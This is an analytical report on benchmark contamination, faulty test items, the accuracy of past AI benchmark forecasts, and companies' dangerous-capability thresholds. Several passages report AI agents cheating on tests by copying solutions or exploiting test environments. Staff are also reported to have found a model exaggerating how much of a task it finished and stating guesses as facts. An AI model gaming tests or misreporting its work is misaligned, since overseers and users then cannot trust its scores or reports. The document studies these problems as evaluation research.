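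Frequent retraining makes date splits harder to use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the training data for some frontier models now run to mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of clean tasks. At LiveCodeBench's original rate of about 40 problems a month, three months would give 120 problems, and two models scoring near 50% would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A single cutoff date can also mislead. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data end in September 2025, but its later training data run to May 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot state no cutoff in the documents that the review covered.

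### Unexpected shifts between benchmarks

Published scores alone can sometimes give a hint of contamination. Zhang and colleagues, whose *Prescriptive Scaling* relates scores to training compute, compared results on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest from February of that year, with results on MATH-500. If both scores follow S-curves in compute, their log-odds should rise together along a straight line:

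log-odds(AIME) = α + β · log-odds(MATH-500) + γP.

P is 1 for models released after the contest and 0 for earlier ones. Only the later models could have trained on the AIME problems, so leaks should make γ positive. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). With that p-value, the 95% interval extends to more than twice the estimate, so the test can't rule out modest contamination.

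The test also can't isolate the effect of leaks. A new training method that helped more with hard contest problems than with MATH-500 would raise γ, and newer models that had memorized more of MATH-500 would lower it. The test takes few resources, but it is better for finding large, widespread effects than for judging a single model.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, and concludes that the benchmark is no longer suitable for measuring progress at the frontier.

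OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others. The remaining seven had miscellaneous problems.

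OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, yet GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

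These examples prove exposure but don't show how much it raised the scores. Wu and colleagues estimate the increase. They count a task as contaminated if the model appears to have trained on the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. To test whether the model trained on the project, they give it the beginnings of distinctive lines of the project's code and count how often it completes them exactly. The method separated leaked tasks from clean ones well on three open models with known training data.

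Without the contaminated tasks, the top ten agents' scores fell by 5% to 12% of their original values. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% on all 500 tasks to 74.7% on the 174 that remained. Losses exceeded 20% on tasks that take people one to four hours, but there were only 42 of these. The leading agent solved 10 of the 17 contaminated ones and 9 of the 25 others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

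The overall loss shrank from 42.5% for a model released in 2023 to 5.2% for one released in 2025, which fits the GSM1k finding that stronger models depend less on leaked answers. Newer models may still benefit from familiarity with the projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment that gave models only the text of an issue and asked them to name the faulty file. Their accuracy was up to 76% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other projects.

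### Scores above an honest ceiling

If no model could legitimately pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%, and the best score in February 2026 would have been within three points of it. Progress also looks faster when measured against this lower ceiling. The log-odds of the best score rose by 1.25 in six months, compared with 0.35 for a ceiling of 100%. The 1.25 figure is too high because models did pass some of the faulty tasks, but those tasks may still have caused much of the apparent slowdown.

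A model can score near the ceiling without having solved all the sound tasks. Suppose it passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. It has then solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, leaving 49 unsolved.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* responded the next day with an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks. Many tests barely checked the required feature. One set of tests preserved a bug from the original project, so a correct solution would fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

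OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some faults let incomplete solutions pass, which does not lower the ceiling on scores. The table leaves out tasks whose main fault was of this kind and is based on the assumption that no honest solution passes the other broken tasks.

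| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks that may fail correct solutions | Implied ceiling | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's engineers | 16.4% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's AI agents | 23.3% | 76.7% | 80.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's engineers | 24.7% | 75.3% | 80.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | a commenter on the earlier audit | 15% to 24% | 76% to 85% | 80.3% |

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is above both ceilings implied by OpenAI's reviews, which is a reason to inspect the runs. The auditors may have been too strict, since a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, but the top-scoring model may also have recalled answers or found them in the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions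 from the projects' histories.

The same warning applies to SWE-bench Verified. The top ten agents together solved 91% of its tasks, and lenient tests probably helped them. Faulty items also lower the ceilings of question-and-answer benchmarks, as they did for MMLU and the original FrontierMath Tier 4.

### Credit without doing the task

Agents can also pass by exploiting the test environment. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes finding such cases by reading runs with unusually high scores. On pass/fail tasks, a dishonest pass gets the same score as an honest one, so METR had another model read the outputs and flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms. Graded scoring can make cheating easier to spot. When Dong and colleagues re-ran Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the measured quantities, two runs that had passed by cheating stood out.

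Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on the opportunities in the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found much higher rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Five of the seven agents were above 50%. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about six points. Neither range gives the rate on an ordinary benchmark. Low rates do not prove honesty either, because, as *CheatBench* (2026) points out, an agent may just not have taken the opportunities that the designers planned.

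*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked at five agent suites, including SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Confirmed cheating generally rose with each model release, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Access to networks and project histories varied between agents, which may explain part of the pattern.

Better test environments can remove some opportunities to cheat. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that reference solutions were accessible to some degree in all four of its agent benchmarks. The Laguna developers removed the solutions left in the task files, checked their own models' runs and found no significant cheating.

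Cheating can make a measurement nearly useless for forecasting. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. METR considers neither figure reliable. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the gap of about 24 times between them equals more than 16 months of progress.

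### Opposite effects on a benchmark's lifetime

A simple formula shows how these problems affect scores:

score = r + (1 − r − f) · s.

Here r is the share of items that a model gets right through recall or cheating, f is the share that are faulty and that it always fails, and s is its success rate on the rest. Leaks and cheating raise the lowest score a model can get, and faulty items lower the highest score.

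If no items are faulty, a model that recalls half of the answers and can solve only 80% of the remaining items scores 90%. At the pace of progress on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark would appear to reach 90% about seven months early. If 16% of the items are faulty and none has leaked, the score levels off at 84% however capable the model becomes. A forecaster who fits a curve to such scores could mistake the plateau for a limit of ability.

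When a benchmark has both leaked answers and faulty items, the errors can partly cancel and leave a plausible score. If 20% of items are leaked (r) and 16% are faulty (f), a model that solves half of the remaining items scores 52%. But two models that differ by ten points on the remaining items differ by only 6.4 points in overall score, so the benchmark sooner becomes unable to rank the best models.

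To help separate the effects of leaked answers and faulty items, researchers can test models on new items of equal difficulty, where a score inflated by leaks should fall. They can also correct the faulty items, which should raise any score those items held down, as happened on FrontierMath.

### Why private test sets may saturate just as fast

Keeping the test items private reduces r, but s still rises as models improve. The survey by Akhtar and colleagues included too few private benchmarks to measure the benefit, but Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* allows a rough estimate. It reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the tasks from private commercial code. GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%, respectively.

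Public scores later rose so fast that those gaps amount to only one or two months of progress, measured in log-odds. If cheating and leaks caused half of that rise, the delay would be two to three months. Even this estimate may overstate the benefit of privacy, because the private code could be harder to work with.

Private items can also leak, because testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to its developer's servers. The GSM1k team did this but kept a few problems entirely private in case the others leaked. It also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, so that outsiders could check it.

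Few people can look for faulty items in a private set until it comes out. Epoch AI, for example, did not report the fatal errors in FrontierMath until 18 months after it released the first problems.

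## How past forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Since 2021, several groups have published predictions of benchmark scores and later compared them with the results. The record is short, but it shows how large the errors were and when forecasters made them.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Its forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on June 30 of the next four years. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. They expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. In log-odds, the score rose nearly four times as far as they had predicted. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best model scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

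The forecasts were closer on two vision benchmarks. On Something Something v2, which tests whether a model recognizes actions in short videos, the forecast was 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. On a version of CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model, the forecast was 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

Their longer-range MATH forecasts were no better. They expected a best score of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. A model had almost reached 52% in 2022. The best score was 69.6% in June 2023, and models passed 90% in September 2024.

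Part of the error may come from small prizes, which averaged about $20 per participant for each question, and from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and put no limit on its width. Samotsvety still gave roughly a three in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be lower than the one a model had reached by June 2022.

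The scores were hard to forecast mainly because there was no trend to extend. Few models had been tested, and all had scored very low. The jump came from one system, Google's Minerva, which had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote among many answers. Google released the result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited one more day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

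### Forecasts made after the jump

Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023 just after Minerva came out. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the MATH forecast, and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th percentile of the MMLU forecast. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated would already result from combining the strengths of two existing models.

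For MATH, Steinhardt listed possible improvements and guessed how many points each would add. Based on the list, Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 19. Steinhardt attributes roughly eight of those points to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest to GPT-4 being larger and better trained. The list left out the effect of more training data. The advantage of such a list over a fitted curve is that a forecaster can make one when only two or three scores are available.

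A larger test came from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) predicted many kinds of events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both groups underestimated AI. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test), while the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In the first round, the superforecasters thought there was a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt blames this on their failure to predict Minerva, and notes that the experts may simply have heard of the result in time.

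### Extrapolating with curves

A more mechanical approach is to extend a curve through past scores. David Owen did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to a summary by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), compute predicted the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. This can happen when each task jumps from failure to success at a different amount of compute, because the average still rises smoothly.

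Pimpale and colleagues compared two ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. The one-step method fits an S-curve directly to an input x, which is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute:

score = σ(ax + b).

The two-step method first predicts a general measure of capability, z, and then converts it into a score:

z = cx + d, then score = σ(ez + f).

They tried two measures of z, a model's Chatbot Arena rating and PC-1, which is the weighted combination of scores on other benchmarks that best captures the differences between models. Substituting the first equation into the second gives another S-curve in x, so both methods predict the same shape. The second method uses more data because it can estimate how capability translates into a score from every model, whereas the speed of the frontier can be estimated only from record-setting models.

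They tested the methods on 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups, then predicted the scores of each group after the first using curves fitted to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
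| Two steps, through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked better than compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training techniques. Some test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are probably smaller than those of a forecast made a year ahead.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Arena ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings. They used Arena ratings because most leading models had public ones. They forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (40 tasks from professional hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1).

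They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and for the best public agents. The scaffold matters a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. For the best agents, they predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best reported score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. On Cybench they predicted 66%, and the best reported score was 82%. On RE-Bench they predicted 0.73 and the best score was 1.13, but the forecast came from runs in which METR had made little effort to get the most out of the models, and the 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems.

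### The survey for 2025

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents. Epoch AI describes them as mostly early-career AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

The median forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and RE-Bench (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). They were too low on OSWorld (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% was seven points too high.

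The accurate median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive because most respondents answered after the largest jump of the period. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. That score already exceeded the median year-end forecast of those who had answered before the announcement. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked respondents answered after o3's score was announced.

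An outdated starting score may have contributed to the miss on Cybench. The survey gave the best score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also argued that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

Measured in log-odds from the starting scores in the survey, progress was 1.9 times as fast as the median respondent expected on Cybench, 1.4 times as fast on OSWorld, and 0.7 times as fast on SWE-bench Verified. If those rates had continued, a forecast of three years to saturation would have been about 17 months too long on Cybench and 15 months too short on SWE-bench Verified.

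*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the actual score as 74.5%. The 72% starting point may have been too high, because AI Digest refused to count o3's first reported score of 71.7% on the grounds that o3 had had five attempts at each task. If so, single-attempt scores rose over those months by more than the 2.5 points between 72% and 74.5%.

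AI Futures Project estimates that the world moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace across all its numerical predictions, including those about revenue and computing power. The result for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's original graph, which contained an error.

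### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's next survey closed on January 25, 2026, and covers scores up to December 31, so its forecasts can't be given final grades yet. It includes a question on the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a prediction market on the same question, has shown a 53% chance of a doubling time under four months. The latest estimate, from November, is about 3.6 months. Traders can change their bets during the year, so the market's odds are not a forecast made in January.

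Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts that month. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had been too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025. For the end of 2026, Cotra expected a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which continued the existing trend. The record had reached 174 by November, although Epoch had changed its method in the meantime. Cotra also expected about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. That is probably too low, since a model scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in September.

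Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) calls the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, so Cotra also looked at individual results. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

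Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, the best models scored about 40 hours, or a working week, on METR's new suite. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would not reach 100 hours by December 31, so Cotra may have overcorrected.

Part of the original error may come from the change of tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' horizons on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's suite and found that each doubling on version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1. Cotra's forecast started from version 1.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours. If the same relation held for longer tasks, 24 hours on version 1.0 would be about 37 hours on version 1.1, close to the November result. Seven models are too few to establish this, and the November result came from yet another suite. Still,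 a time-horizon forecast needs to specify the test version.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts also made forecasts that were too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a commenter on it points out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted to about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 got five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

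In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This implies a doubling time of about seven months, the long-run average in METR's first data. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert did not expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030, but with a doubling time of seven months it would grow from 3.1 to eight hours in under a year.

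Cotra's August review covered broader abilities, such as playing games and organizing events. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. AI still seemed far from organizing a 100-guest wedding entirely on its own. Cotra notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI, a bias that benchmarks share.

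### Whether the errors follow a pattern

The table lists 20 of these forecasts. The interval column gives the published range or shows where the result fell in the forecast, and a dash means the table gives no interval. For Pimpale and colleagues, the column gives their 95% interval for the date of a higher target score.

| Forecaster | Made | Benchmark and target date | Prediction | Interval | Outcome | Prediction was |
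|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Aug 2021 | MATH, Jun 2022 | 12.7% | outside 90% range | 50.3% | too low |
| Hypermind | Aug 2021 | MMLU, Jun 2022 | 57.1% | outside 90% range | 67.5% | too low |
| Hypermind | Aug 2021 | Something Something v2, Jun 2022 | 73.0% | inside 90% range | 75.3% | slightly low |
| Hypermind | Aug 2021 | altered CIFAR-10, Jun 2022 | 70.4% | inside 90% range | 66.6% | too high |
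| Hypermind | Jul 2022 | MMLU, Jun 2023 | 72.5% | far outside range | 86.4% | too low |
| Steinhardt | Jul 2022 | MATH, Jun 2023 | just above outcome | 41st percentile | 69.6% | slightly high |
| Steinhardt | Jul 2022 | MMLU, Jun 2023 | below outcome | 66th percentile | 86.4% | slightly low |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified, Dec 2025 | 88% | – | 80.9% | too high |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | Cybench, Dec 2025 | 62% | – | 82% | too low |
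| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | OSWorld, Dec 2025 | 60% | – | 72.6% | too low |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath, Dec 2025 | 40% | – | 40.7% | close |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench, Dec 2025 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 | close |
| Pimpale and colleagues | early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, Jan 2026 | 87% | 90% score: Oct 2025 to Sep 2027 | 80.9% | too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues | early 2025 | Cybench, Jan 2026 | 66% | 90% score: Apr 2026 to Apr 2029 | 82% | too low |
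| Pimpale and colleagues | early 2025 | RE-Bench, Jan 2026 | 0.73 | score of 1: Aug 2025 to May 2033 | 1.13 | too low |
| *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | – | 74.5% | too high |
| Expert panel | late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | – | at least 33% | too low |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | 50% time horizon, Dec 2026 | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) | about 40 hours by Nov | too low |
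| Cotra | Jan 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, Dec 2026 | 169 | – | 174 by Nov | too low |
| Expert panel | spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, Dec 2026 | 3.4 hours | – | 3.1 hours by May | probably too low |

Thirteen of the 20 predictions were too low, five were too high and two were close. The clearest underestimates came just before a new method arrived, on MATH before Minerva and on FrontierMath before o3. Forecasts made just after these jumps were much more accurate. This fits the idea that forecasters can predict how quickly a known method will improve but not when the next one will appear, although the evidence comes from only two jumps.

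The evidence that forecasters overestimate scores near the ceiling is weaker because it comes almost entirely from SWE-bench Verified. Some survey respondents reasoned that scores rise quickly to about 90% once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Scores on SWE-bench Verified didn't, which puzzled Epoch AI because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI's later audit suggests a ceiling nearer 84%, whereas Pimpale and colleagues had assumed 100%. An S-curve with the lower ceiling could not have predicted 87%. On MATH, the forecast was too low. The experts in the 2022 tournament expected 80% in 2024, but o1 scored 95% on a sample of the problems that September.

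Hypermind's 90% intervals were too narrow. Three of the six results that Steinhardt graded fell outside them. If the intervals had been accurate and the results independent, three or more misses would happen only about one time in 60. Pimpale and colleagues' interval for when models would match the human expert on RE-Bench was too wide. It spanned almost eight years, so it contained the right answer but was little use for planning. Models matched the expert by late 2025, about a year before the central estimate.

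### Human judgment and fitted curves

The survey covered three of the same benchmarks as the curves of Pimpale and colleagues, at almost the same date. The curves were off by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench, and the survey medians by 7 and 20. On RE-Bench the survey was nearly exact and the curve was far too low, partly because it was fitted to runs with little elicitation. Both methods erred in the same direction on all three benchmarks. Many respondents were probably extrapolating from the same scores, so agreement between a survey and a curve is weak evidence that either is right.

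In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple extension of the current trend across the 38 questions resolved so far. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend either. However, most of these questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, where quantities often change slowly. Extending the trend is harder to beat on those questions than on a benchmark whose score can jump from 7% to 50% in a day.

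*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tests a simple rule, that a benchmark score next year will equal the latest one. The rule's average error was about a third lower than that of predicting the mean of all past scores. It is a useful baseline that more complicated methods should beat, but it predicts record scores poorly because they can only stay the same or rise.

Language models can also predict scores from written descriptions of the tests. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's predictions for 2025 were off by 14.8 points on average. It was better at predicting which of two scores would be higher. A designer could use such predictions to choose the harder of two planned benchmarks, but the errors are too large for predicting when either will saturate.

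The record is too small to show which approach is best. The 20 forecasts in the table cover 16 outcomes in four periods: the year to June 2022, the year to June 2023, 2025 and 2026. Within each period, a few new models and methods raised scores on several benchmarks at once, so the outcomes are not independent, and the table provides perhaps four tests of whether forecasters can judge the overall pace of progress. Forecasters mostly underestimated scores in the first and last periods, the best of them were about right in the second, and the errors in the third went both ways.

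## Planning tests of dangerous capabilities

A forecast that is too low does more harm when a company relies on low scores to show that its model is safe. The leading AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must add protections, such as filters that block certain answers or limits on who can use the model. Companies have often cited a new model's poor results on particular tests as evidence that it is below a threshold.

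### How a test rules out danger

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold, called CB-2, for models that could replace the few leading experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so companies use rule-out tests, which are easier tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do. A model that fails them is probably below the threshold.

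A high score on a rule-out test does not prove that a model has reached the danger threshold, because a model that can do the easier tasks may still lack something else the threshold requires. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two of its biology tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. Each rule-out test therefore needs a reassurance limit, a score above which the company no longer counts the result as evidence of safety and has to look for other evidence.

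A test can lose its ability to rule out a dangerous capability long before it saturates. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic's limit is 22.1%, the average score of the experts who took the test. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so the test can no longer rule out the capability, though it has up to 42 points of headroom and can still track progress.

A low score is reassuring only if the test gave the model a fair chance to show the ability. Models sometimes refuse dangerous questions, so Anthropic took several biology scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. Limits on time and tokens can also lower scores. In one biology test, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and it might have scored higher with more.

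### Automated AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic's tests of AI research ability could no longer be used to rule out its safety level 4. Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level to release it with level 3 protections. For AI research, level 4 meant the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models with automated research tasks, but Opus 4.6 saturated them. One task measured how much a model could speed up a program. The limit was a 100-fold speedup, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic associates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

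The company then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model met the level 4 description, and they said no. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz accepted the release but wrote that the system for such decisions "has broken down".

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February risk report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of 16 researchers about the use of the company's models. The survey was too small to rule out much, because even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no, as many as 17% of its researchers might have said yes. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people's answers to such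 questions are poorly calibrated. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

By September, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically sped up the company's progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained doubling. The company did not run its old automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It relied most on its staff's daily use of the model. Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished and ignored instructions.

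Models have not yet reached the threshold on CoBench, a newer test. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have cut its investigations short.

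Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives a score of 54.8% for April's Claude Mythos Preview on what appears to be the same test, and describes a big jump since then. If the test has a slope of 4, the best score would rise from 54.8% to 85% in about eight months at a growth rate of 0.55 units a year, or in about four months at 1.1. Nobody outside the company knows the slope, but a test with these properties would not stay useful for many more releases.

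Anthropic also gave METR ten working days with Mythos 5.1. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with constant, objective feedback. It was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR tentatively concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

In November, Anthropic again placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the AI research threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects this decision because METR had just estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The threshold is also a doubling, and METR's estimate is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has reached it.

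### Biology

The table compares Mythos 5.1's results with the limits of six automated biology tests. The first four concern known weapons and the last two concern new ones.

| Test | Limit | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 80% | 81% |
| Long virology task 2 | 80% | 87% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | 58% |
| DNA design | all 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| RNA design and prediction | 75th percentile of 57 people | above the limit |
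| Predicting whether a viral shell will form | accuracy of an existing protein model | above the limit |

Only the DNA design test is still below its limit, and Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work. The company no longer tries to rule out that a model has crossed the lower biology threshold, which covers help with known weapons. It assumes that Mythos 5.1 has crossed this threshold and applies the protections.

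Anthropic relies mainly on expert judgment to rule out the higher threshold, CB-2. It asked specialists to work with the model on dangerous scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. Because the three chemists differed so widely, replacing one of them could change the result considerably.

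In a separate, less reassuring exercise, five biologists, each with a partner skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. The two teams that included plant specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. In this case, the model had mostly compensated for the generalists' lack of plant expertise, which is close to what CB-2 describes. Anthropic still ruled out CB-2 because the model rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

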